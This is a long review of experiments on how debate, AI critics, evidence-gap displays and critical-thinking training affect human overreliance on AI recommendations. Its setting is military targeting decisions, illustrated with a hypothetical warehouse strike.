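A devil's advocate argues against the recommendation with nobody defending it. In 2018, researchers proposed debate between AI systems, partly to fix a similar problem in supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. In a debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and can expose each other's mistakes, and a person decides.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Before and after the debate, people picked the statement they believed. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

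Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy showed no real change (51.3% to 48.8%). The adviser is a fair stand-in for a fluent assistant, and for a devil's advocate whose arguments nobody rebuts.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the people who read debates started out less accurate and had more room to improve. A final score of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and someone who approved strikes with that accuracy would be wrong about two times in five.

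People's more confident judgments after the debate were more often right, though. In the pooled results, 61% of all final judgments were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A planning team might therefore treat doubt that remains after a debate as a reason to collect more evidence.

Accuracy also rose, from 43.1% to 62.5%, when Carro and colleagues used voting to combine the independent judgments of people who had read the same debate. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. These results favour having several members of a targeting cell record their views separately before anyone speaks.

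*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which covers claims about COVID-19, also favours debate over a single adviser. It gives the clearest warning about one-sided counter-arguments too. When the adviser disagreed with people's initial beliefs, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% overall, and from 65.5% to 52.6% among those who began with mainstream scientific views. Those people usually started out right, so the adviser was talking some of them out of correct beliefs.

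Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments in which debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could consult a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat simply asking the judge for an answer. Debate could help in the warehouse case, because a model with access to the files could find the picture's date and the origin of each report much faster than the analyst could. If both models work only from the assistant's summary, they can only guess at these details, however fluent their arguments are.

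### Leaving out the verdict

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a more radical change, to stop giving recommendations for some decisions. Miller imagines two friends. Bluster always tells you what they think the right answer is, even when they are not confident, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. In a survey during one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

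Miller calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI and supports it with research on how experts decide. Experts tend to use intuition to narrow a problem down to a few options, then look for evidence about each. A recommendation cuts this process short by fixing their attention on one option. A judge-first design only delays the recommendation, whereas an evaluative tool never makes one. People can still fixate on their own first idea, so the tool has to show them the evidence against it.

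Miller recommends this approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore. Many deliberate targeting decisions meet these conditions, but few time-sensitive ones do. People's stated preferences may also change once they have to do the work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study from medicine, notes that the approach takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

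Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built and tested such a tool. It scores each piece of evidence x for a hypothesis h as

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The fraction divides the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A positive score supports the hypothesis, a negative score counts against it, and the tool adds up the scores.

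In the experiments, people judged from six features whether a house would have a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer with the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence with the answer hidden, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, also without the AI's answer.

People who saw the evidence for every price made more accurate decisions than people who saw a recommendation, and they were less likely to end up with the AI's answer when it was wrong. They were slightly more likely than the recommendation group to miss the AI's answer when it was right, but less likely to miss it than people who saw only the evidence for the AI's answer and not the answer itself. This is one of the more encouraging results for designs meant to reduce overreliance, because accuracy also rose, which did not happen with forcing functions in the meal experiment.

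The method would be harder to use on the warehouse. Probabilities for house sales can be calculated from thousands of records, but nobody has comparable records of warehouses, informants and army trucks. An analyst or a language model would have to estimate the probabilities, and the display could make those guesses look like measurements.

The other obstacle is that adding up scores assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, as the model in the house experiment does. The two reports about the warehouse would then count as two independent sources, although both come from one informant. A display of competing hypotheses could therefore repeat the assistant's original mistake.

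Participants in Le and colleagues' experiments also relied more on the displayed evidence and less on their own background knowledge. That is probably good when the display is complete, but it could do harm if an analyst knows something the display leaves out, such as that the town's food market gets its supplies from that street.

### The version intelligence analysts already use

Intelligence analysts have long had a manual method for weighing hypotheses, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised it to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks where the evidence conflicts with an explanation, and tries to rule explanations out. In the warehouse example, the trucks would fit both a depot and a wholesaler,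 so they would do little to show which it is.

In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel published a test of the analysis of competing hypotheses. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with a statistically correct answer. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The evidence was mixed on whether it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

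This result deserves more weight than its size suggests, because the participants did the kind of work that targeting analysts do. Software could ensure that analysts complete every step, but it would not improve the judgments they enter in the table. An analyst who gives each report its own row will still count an informant twice if two of the reports come from the same person.

### Responding to what the person thinks

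An AI can also respond to the person's reasoning instead of giving everyone the same argument. One way is a contrastive explanation, which gives reasons to choose the AI's answer over the one the person would probably have picked, whereas an ordinary explanation gives only the reasons for the AI's answer.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested contrastive explanations with 628 people who had to recommend physical exercises. A model predicted what a typical person would choose, and the explanation covered only the differences between that choice and the AI's. The main benefit was that people who saw these explanations improved more at doing the task by themselves than people who saw ordinary ones. Their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate.

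Some participants had to give their own answer first, and then the AI compared its choice with theirs. They learned about as much as the people whose answers the AI had predicted, but felt less competent and less in control.

For the warehouse, a contrastive explanation might be "depot rather than wholesaler, because both reports mention ammunition". This helps by showing the analyst that the recommendation depends on the reports, so the analyst knows to trace them. But it is still an argument for the AI's answer, and an analyst who doesn't trace the reports has only received a shorter and more persuasive case for the strike. Analysts with stronger skills of their own may catch more errors in the long run, though the experiment covered only short-term learning.

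There is less evidence on plan critics. The closest test is the 21-person study in which Reicherts and colleagues found that the commenting assistant for investors led to only slightly better decisions. They also describe deliberative AI, in which the person and the AI both give their views and then discuss where they disagree. That would use the analyst's time well if the two disagreed about how much the old picture proves, but it would not help if both had overlooked how old it was.

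The US Combatant Commands, which run military operations around the world, funded early work on these designs at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) offer seven kinds of instruction for turning a language model into a devil's advocate, such as asking it to give rival explanations or to state when its own explanation may be unreliable. They have not tested whether any of these instructions work.

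One of the seven could backfire in targeting. It prompts users who disagree with the AI to consider whether they have missed factors behind its decision. This would nudge an analyst who doubted the depot label back towards accepting it.

### Three ways to fail

#### Talking people out of the right answer

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 strike recommendations are right, and that a critic persuades people to drop 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Although that threefold difference would be a good result, the critic would stop 90 right strikes as well as 30 wrong ones. About 8% of the remaining strikes would be wrong, compared with 10% without the critic. That could be a good trade given the harm a wrong strike does, but the people using the critic would see it as a nuisance.

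The best-supported remedy is to have another model answer the objection, since people did better after debates than with a single adviser in both sets of experiments. Another is to have the analyst check an objection instead of rejecting the target because of it. If the analyst responds to "the picture is old" by ordering a new one, a mistaken objection delays the decision but the depot stays on the list. This works for deliberate targets, but a force may lose a time-sensitive target while it waits.

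#### Sharing the same mistakes

If the assistant wrongly treats the two reports as independent, a critic built on the same model may make the same mistake. It would then criticize the label on other grounds and miss the worst error. The analyst might conclude that the recommendation had survived a serious challenge.

The best available evidence for this worry comes from experiments by Carro and colleagues, in which panels of AI judges read a debate and then discussed it. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. With a mixture of models, lone judges gave up the right answer 18.7% of the time and corrected the wrong one 25.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of identical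 models got slightly worse.

This supports building the critic on a different model from the assistant. The evidence is indirect, because the judges were AI models and those in the mixed panels also had different personas. Different models can also share errors, especially when they read the same summary. For the warehouse, giving the critic access to the original files is probably more important.

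Carro and colleagues found little support for letting an AI judge the debate to save the analyst's time. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance.

#### Being ignored

People can soon stop listening to a critic that always objects. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, some participants decided to ignore the machine devil's advocate when it repeated an argument, and one wrote "Let the devil dance by its own". This happened within eight cases, whereas an analyst might see hundreds of objections in a month.

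An obvious remedy is for the AI to object less often. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 138 groups of three people, who made a hiring decision in which each member held some facts that the others lacked. The same can happen in a targeting cell if one person knows the picture's date and another knows where the reports came from. After each new message, a model scored how useful it would be to step in, and the AI spoke only if the score passed a threshold. It raised an alternative when people agreed quickly without exploring other options, and it also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members.

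All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with the AI, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. The AI's only information about the candidates was what people wrote in the chat, so it improved the decision without supplying an answer.

The effect is large, but it is unclear how much of it came from the objections. Nearly every participant also saw a summary, and many groups received prompts. Groups counted as correct only if they were unanimous, and those with the AI were much more likely to reach agreement, so some of the gain may reflect better coordination rather than better judgment. Participants also had no AI recommendation to resist.

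Showing fewer points may help too. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write notes on how each fact about a person might explain an AI's prediction of their income or risk of reoffending. Showing people every note, all at once or one by one, did not significantly improve their accuracy. Accuracy rose and overreliance fell when an algorithm picked a few notes, using data on how earlier participants had reacted to them. The notes justified the AI's prediction instead of attacking it, so the study is better evidence about how much to show than about whether objections help. Still, a single objection about the age of the picture will probably help more than a list of seven that includes it.

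If a critic rarely objects, people may take its silence as approval. When it objects to one target in ten, an analyst may check the other nine less carefully than they would have without it. No experiment described here ran long enough to show whether this happens. A designer could guard against it by listing what the critic checked and what it could not check, so that "no objection" on the warehouse would appear next to "origin of reports: not recorded".

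## Does it help to show what evidence is missing, old or assumed?

An evidence-gap display would put notes such as "origin of reports: not recorded" next to every recommendation. Such a note gives an analyst something to check without being an argument for or against the depot. The idea makes sense only if people tend to miss the gaps by themselves, and there is fairly good evidence that they do. There is less evidence that a display fixes the problem.

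### Why people overlook missing evidence

The best-known experiment comes from *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). The researchers gave experienced mechanics a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven main branches, including a weak battery, a faulty ignition system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged on each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches.

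The cases from the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems", but that branch grew only about half as much as it should have. The researchers describe people as "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out.

An analyst reading the assistant's reply about the warehouse is probably less able than the mechanics to notice what is missing. The mechanics had seen many cars with flat batteries, and their tree had a branch for causes it didn't list. The reply has no equivalent, and its label, picture and two reports are consistent with each other, so the analyst has little reason to ask what it omits.

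People also judged a cause to be more important when the tree split it into two branches. The two reports about ammunition could have a similar effect, because one informant's story appears twice on the screen.

Nobody was recommending anything to the mechanics, so the experiment doesn't show how often overlooking an omission leads to a bad decision.

### What the display could show about the warehouse

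Suppose the analyst's screen listed the following next to the word "depot".

| Type of gap | What the analyst would see | What the software would need |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Picture is 14 months old | The date of the picture |
| Independence | Two reports, one informant | A source code on each report |
| Expected evidence | No guards or fence found | A record of what someone looked for |
| Conflict | Trade directory lists a food wholesaler here | Access to the directory |
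| Assumption | Army still uses the building | Someone, or some model, that notices the assumption |

The age of a picture is the easiest item to show, but the analyst can't tell from it how far to discount the picture. If buildings in the town have a 2% chance of changing hands each month, there is about a 75% chance that the army still holds the building after 14 months. At 5% a month, the chance is about 49%. Either way, the picture is still good evidence that the building has loading doors. A useful warning would identify the claim that is out of date ("occupant not confirmed since the picture was taken") rather than just mark the picture as old.

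To check whether two reports are independent, the software needs some way to tell if they share a source. Intelligence services often hide an informant's identity, but a code for each informant would be enough for the software to count two reports from the same person as one. The code would not help if two informants had heard the same rumour.

Expected evidence is more complicated. Suppose a picture of a real depot would show guards or a fence 80% of the time, and a picture of an ordinary warehouse would show them 10% of the time. If the analyst looks and finds neither, the odds of a depot should change by a factor of

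0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22

In the earlier example, the informant's story tripled the odds. Finding no guards would then lower them to about two-thirds of their starting value. But if nobody looked for guards, or the picture was too blurred to show them, the odds should stay tripled. Showing "no guards" in both cases would be misleading, so the display has to distinguish "looked and found none" from "not checked".

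Software that merges all the evidence into one number can hide conflicts between sources. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, make this objection to standard probability models. A confidence of 60% might come from one weak source or from two strong sources that contradict each other, and the analyst can't tell which from the number alone. If there is one weak source, the analyst needs more evidence, but if two sources conflict, at least one is wrong or has been misread, and finding the error could settle the question.

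Assumptions are the hardest item, since they are usually things that nobody wrote down.

### Asking people to name the assumptions

One way to address this is to have the person look for the assumptions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task the AI supplied a plan of four to six steps and a draft. The researchers put a mistake in three of the five plans: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, so comparing the two would not expose the mistake.

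People rated how ready the work was, went through one of four procedures, rated it again and wrote feedback. One group clicked a button to proceed. Another group picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI must have assumed in choosing it, either from a short list or in their own words. A third group answered "what if" questions, choosing the most critical step and considering what would happen if it failed or changed. The last group answered the assumption questions and then the "what if" questions.

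Ghosh and colleagues counted people as overrelying if they accepted a flawed plan or draft. Overreliance was lowest in the group that named assumptions and highest in the "what if" group, and only the difference between those two groups was statistically reliable (p = 0.008 after correcting for the number of comparisons). Naming assumptions did not reliably reduce overreliance compared with clicking a button, which is the comparison that matters most for deciding whether to add the questions at all.

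A statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and between tasks reversed two of the raw results. In the model, people who named assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people who clicked the button (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002), and people judged the flawed plans more accurately than the sound ones. Both contradictions would disappear if the model had counted wrong answers instead of right ones, and the adjusted result would then be good evidence for the assumption questions. This is only a guess, though, so it seems best to treat the benefit over no questions as unproven.

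The assumption questions at least seem to take little mental effort. The four groups' ratings of overall load did not differ reliably, and people found the assumption questions less demanding than the combined set. The combined set was no better at reducing overreliance, but people rated it the most helpful. Ghosh and colleagues write that people found the "what if" questions more helpful than the assumption questions, but that difference was not statistically reliable.

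The researchers suggest that assumptions may be easier to work with than "what if" questions because they are already part of each step of a plan, whereas a "what if" question requires people to imagine a different plan and follow its consequences. This seems plausible for the warehouse. Asking "What if the picture is misleading?" could lead people almost anywhere, while asking "What does this assume about who uses the building today?" leads them to the date of the picture.

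The researchers also interviewed 12 other people who had tried the button, the assumption questions and the "what if" questions. Six preferred the assumption questions, four the "what if" questions and one the button. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking. When the assumption question came up, they went back to the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the source document. Both kinds of question often sent people back to source documents they had barely looked at. This might be the most valuable effect in the warehouse case, because the analyst can find both problems by opening the files.

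Three interviewees thought the assumption questions were the least useful procedure, typically because the AI's reasoning already seemed clear to them. That is worrying in targeting, since reasoning can seem clear because it leaves out the awkward parts.

Another difficulty in applying this design to targeting is that a language model wrote the lists of possible assumptions that people chose from. If a model treats two reports as independent but doesn't identify that as an assumption, its list is unlikely to include "these reports have different sources". People could type their own answers, but the fault-tree experiment suggests that many would choose only from the list.

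### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A display could also highlight the doubtful parts of the recommendation itself. The most impressive result for highlighting comes from one of the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where a coloured path ended overreliance. But software can detect with certainty that a path crosses a wall, which it can't do for most errors in a written recommendation.

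Highlighting based on the model's own confidence would not help with the warehouse, because the assistant is highly confident that the building is a depot. Highlighting based on the records would do better, because a program can compare a picture's date with today's and highlight "is a military depot" when the sentence is a claim about the present based on old evidence.

Another option is to show users the model's reasoning. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a tool that turns a language model's long chain of reasoning into a tree of short notes that users can edit or delete. Pointing at a sentence in the answer highlights the notes connected to it. The tool also stops to ask the user for missing context. An early version stopped at every note, and users quickly lost patience, so the researchers limited the stops to points where the model needed clarification.

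In a study with 16 people, participants reported being more aware of the assumptions in the model's reasoning than with a simpler editable version, and more confident in their final decisions. They were making personal decisions with trade-offs and no clear right answer, so the study can't show whether that confidence was justified. The confidence of Shaw and Nave's chatbot users was not. An analyst who has edited a reasoning tree about the warehouse may feel they have checked the evidence when they have only checked the model's account of it.

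### The Navy's display

The closest military precedent began with two opposite mistakes. In 1987 the commander of the frigate USS Stark did not engage an approaching aircraft that he believed was harmless, and its attack killed dozens of the crew. In 1988 the commander of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an approaching Iranian airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing everyone aboard. A display that only made officers more hesitant might have helped on the Vincennes, but it would not have helped on the Stark.

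After these incidents the US Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why it is hard even for experts to work out what an aircraft is and what it intends. A crew with complete data would use about twelve variables, and two or three of them rarely settle the question. An aircraft below 10,000 feet is more worrying than one above 20,000, but many fly in between. A pilot who doesn't answer radio warnings may be attacking, may be harassing the ship, or may not have the right radio.

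The programme produced a prototype display for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who decide whether to engage. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes one panel, Basis for Assessment, that is very close to an evidence-gap display. For a selected aircraft, it listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, the missing information, and the assumptions needed to accept the assessment. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might mean assuming that it carries a weapon. An officer who sees that assumption listed can send a friendly aircraft to check.

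The prototype's alert list also showed each alert's age instead of its arrival time, because officers want to know how old an alert is. For the same reason, labeling the warehouse picture "14 months old" would be better than giving its date.

The researchers tested an earlier version of the prototype on eight expert Navy teams in a simulator. Each team went through four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with the prototype and two without it. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not near the end. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they had less need to exchange basic data by voice. The prototype made them no more or less likely to warn approaching aircraft or to aim targeting radar at them.

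This is good evidence that a better display can help experts under pressure, but weak evidence that showing gaps in the information helps. Morrison and colleagues did not have the resources to test each panel separately, and the prototype also included a plot of each aircraft's movements and a schedule of planned responses. The officers mostly looked at those panels and at the summary of each aircraft's data. The display improved timely defence, which has more to do with the Stark's mistake than with the Vincennes's. The experiment did not directly measure how often teams would have fired on a harmless aircraft.

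The officers said that the evidence panel helped substantially when the data were conflicting or ambiguous and they had time to use it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. However, they found panels that were mostly text harder to use, and a list of evidence and assumptions is mostly text.

An earlier analysis of how Navy officers reason suggests why they would use such a panel only occasionally. When they were working out what was going on, about 87% of their information exchanges involved matching events to patterns they already knew. Another 12% involved building an explanation for events that didn't fit, which the evidence panel was meant to support. Targeting staff may reason similarly, in which case the display would matter in a minority of decisions. It could still be worth having if the worst mistakes occur in those decisions.

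### Teaching officers to look for gaps

TADMUS also funded training to help officers find the gaps without a special display. Cohen and colleagues taught them to check whether an argument was incomplete, conflicted with other evidence, or depended on an assumption that nobody had examined.

The training included a list of what a real attack should involve: a reason for the country to attack, a reason to choose this ship and this type of aircraft, and a way for the pilot to have found the ship. Less experienced officers tended to look mainly at speed, altitude, range and heading, and the list gave them a way to notice missing evidence. For instance, an aircraft that turns towards the ship looks hostile, but it may have been too far away to know the ship was there.

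Officers also practised with an imaginary crystal ball. An instructor told them that the ball is never wrong and had shown their conclusion to be false, then asked them to explain the same evidence another way. Each explanation exposes an assumption to check. If an analyst had concluded that the warehouse was a depot, for example, they might suggest that the army has moved out, that the trucks were collecting food, or that the informant was lying.

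The method can work in either direction. In one real incident in the Gulf of Sidra, an unidentified aircraft flew towards a US ship and then began to circle. The tactical action officer could explain this as an attack only by assuming that the pilot's radar had broken and that the pilot had then chosen to circle in plain view. The captain thought it was a friendly aircraft with a broken radio, poorly flying the triangular pattern that identifies returning aircraft. Both explanations relied on awkward assumptions, but the captain's were less implausible, and the captain was right.

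The researchers gave 90 minutes of training to 40 officers at one Navy school, while another 20 heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. At another school, 35 officers took tests before and after a longer course, with no comparison group. In both studies, the officers judged the intentions of aircraft and ships in a simulator that paused three times per scenario for questions.

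At each pause, trained officers in the first school found 1.4 pieces of evidence that conflicted with an assessment, and untrained officers found 0.9. Officers at the second school found 1.6 before the course and 2.6 after it, and their alternative explanations rose from 2.7 to 3.8. An expert who rated the second group's arguments without knowing which came from before or after the course found no drop in quality, so the officers were not just adding weaker arguments.

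Accuracy, measured as agreement with an expert's assessment, was much higher with training in one scenario at each school but no different in the other. In the scenario where training helped, trained officers at the first school agreed with the expert 77% of the time, compared with 43% for untrained officers. At the second school, agreement rose from 60% to 81% after training. The expert was a single retired officer who had designed the scenarios. The second school had no comparison group, so some of its gain could have come from practice.

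In the scenario where training helped at the first school, an approaching contact might have been taking part in a rescue or using it as cover for an attack. The untrained officers were more likely than the trained ones to judge it hostile. The expert, like the trained officers, leaned towards thinking it was helping with the rescue. This is some evidence that looking for gaps can prevent a mistake like the one on the Vincennes, although the differences in what officers said they would do were not statistically reliable.

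Focusing on gaps did not make either group less confident, and the second group's confidence rose slightly. A related test by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, found the same with Army officers, and the training did not make them oversensitive to new information. These results may reassure commanders who worry that a focus on gaps will leave officers unable to decide.

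None of these officers had an AI recommendation to resist. All of them were told to list conflicting evidence and propose alternatives, but untrained officers at the first school still found fewer conflicts than trained ones. A targeting screen that simply asks "what conflicts with this?" may therefore get poor answers from people who have never practised finding conflicting evidence. Combining the screen with training would probably help, though no experiment here tested the two together.

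### What people conclude when nothing is flagged

An evidence-gap display can flag only the problems that its records reveal. If nobody recorded the sources of two reports, the software will count them as separate evidence and show no warning that they may not be independent. The analyst may take the missing warning as approval, just as they might when a critic rarely objects.

Suppose that without a display, analysts catch 20% of wrong recommendations, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. With a display, they catch half of the wrong recommendations that carry a flag. But they relax about the others and catch only 5% of those. If the display flags a share f of all wrong recommendations, the share they catch is

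0.5 × f + 0.05 × (1 − f)

If analysts catch 20% of wrong recommendations without the display, and with it catch 50% when the records expose a problem and 5% when they don't, the display helps only if the records expose a problem in more than a third of wrong recommendations. If they do so in 60%, analysts catch 32% of wrong recommendations. If they do so in only 20%, analysts catch 14%, fewer than without the display. The 50% and 5% are guesses, and none of the experiments above measured how much less carefully people check unflagged items. That seems like the most important thing for a military trial to measure.

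The calculation suggests that good records matter at least as much as good screen design. If a force doesn't record where its reports come from, a display that appears to check the evidence could make its analysts' judgments worse.

Designers can reduce the risk by showing every check, including those the software could not do. The warehouse entry would then always have a line for the origin of the reports, reading "one informant", "two informants" or "not recorded". A general notice that other evidence may be missing would probably help much less. The mechanics underestimated the "all other problems" branch even though it was in front of them.

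Almost every target has some missing information. If each one carries a dozen notes about the gaps, analysts will probably stop reading them, as some people stopped listening to the machine devil's advocate. The display should probably give most space to gaps that could change the decision, such as who uses the warehouse now, rather than the age of its roof.

No design can reveal every gap. If a clinic opened next door to a target last month and appears in no database, the software has no old date, conflicting record or blank field to flag. To notice the clinic, someone would need a recent picture and would have to look at more than the target building.

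## Do the results hold for trained people making life-and-death decisions?

An analyst's decision to order a new picture depends partly on who the analyst is, and most of the experiments so far tested other kinds of people. For the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues paid online workers in the US $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and gave the best performer in each batch another $3. The only penalty for a wrong answer was a lower chance of winning that bonus. A few experiments used vets, doctors, Navy officers or intelligence analysts, but none gave serving personnel a wrong targeting recommendation from an AI and tested whether one of these designs helped them reject it.

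Officers differ from online workers in ways that could make them more or less likely to defer to AI. An officer who might face an inquiry has a strong reason to check. But Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a system partly because it spreads the blame if things go wrong. A judge-first screen might weaken this, since an analyst who wrote "can't tell" and then approved the strike would find it hard to blame the software. Analysts might also learn to write something vaguer.

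Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found only limited differences between ranks in how far they trusted AI. The survey measured attitudes, not how officers actually use AI. Rank still matters because, as Lushenko points out, leaders set the norms for how subordinates adopt AI. If a commander clicks through every prompt, the analysts will probably do the same.

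Fear may lead people to trust the machine too little. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system on the Vincennes had correctly identified the airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. A judge-first design might have made this worse, because the crew would have committed to "hostile" before seeing the correct answer. None of the experiments below deprived people of sleep or put them in danger.

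### Simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing a judge-first design on lethal decisions. Its two experiments involved 135 people in a university laboratory and 423 people online, who did not have to be soldiers. To make the task feel serious, the researchers reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

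In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each image marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said whether the people in it were enemies or civilians and how confident they were. A robot gave its own view, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

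| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72% | 65% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answer right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The drone participants gave up their own answer more than half the time, whereas the radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues revised only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's flags. This is probably because the radiologists could still see the X-ray, while the drone participants had only a memory of a brief image. The drone participants' average confidence in their first answer was about 55 out of 100, and those who kept their answer had been more confident to begin with.

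Committing to an answer first therefore seems to protect people only if they have good grounds for that answer. An analyst who has read the warehouse files does, but an operator who glimpsed a truck on drone video may not.

People who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed, although its agreement was no better than a coin toss. This is a problem for any procedure that treats a decision as settled when the person and the machine give the same answer.

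The experiments don't show that judging first failed, because no group saw the robot's answer before giving their own. Deferring to the robot was fairly reasonable from the participants' point of view, because they had no way to check its answers, never learned who had been right, and in the online experiment rated it as better at the task than themselves. An accurate robot would have improved their answers. The results do show how readily people assume that a machine is competent when they have no evidence either way.

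### Cadets identifying aircraft

In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. Participants learned three identifying features, such as the shape of the tail, and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst before they could revise their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

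As Kahn and colleagues summarise the results, people changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested. Automation bias also varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overrate their knowledge. A short introduction to AI could therefore make analysts more prone to automation bias than no introduction, though this inference comes from comparing people with different backgrounds, not from testing the effect of teaching.

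Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and skill at the task.

This is encouraging, but the cause is unclear. West Point both selects its cadets and teaches them about AI. The civilians took part three years earlier, in several countries, and scored 52% in the practice rounds, where guessing would get 50%. The cadets scored 77%. The adjustment should account for some of that difference, but it can't show that military training was responsible.

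The researchers also report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of rounds. These figures probably overstate underreliance, because they count everyone who kept their answer after receiving right advice, which seems to include people whose answer already matched it. The analysis covers 516 of the roughly 524 easy rounds in which cadets should have had AI advice. If the advice was right in half of those 516, cadets kept their answer in 229 of about 258 rounds, or 89%, and in most of these they had probably been right already. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the cadets' resistance to wrong advice also led them to reject more right advice.

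Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference among civilians. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not help in this experiment. It could help with a real system if the tests resembled the job at hand. For example, a system that passed its tests on desert airfields may do badly on warehouses at the edge of a town.

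### Soldiers judging strikes

The largest study of military personnel points towards distrust. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of a targeting system and tested it on Israeli military personnel. The two experiments involved 2,015 people in total, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

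Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

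The result is good evidence that soldiers don't defer to a machine simply because it is a machine. It is much weaker evidence about overreliance, because it compares two sources and doesn't measure how many wrong recommendations people accepted. If soldiers approved 70% of bad strikes proposed by officers and 60% of those proposed by software, they would be averse to the algorithm and still overrely on it badly.

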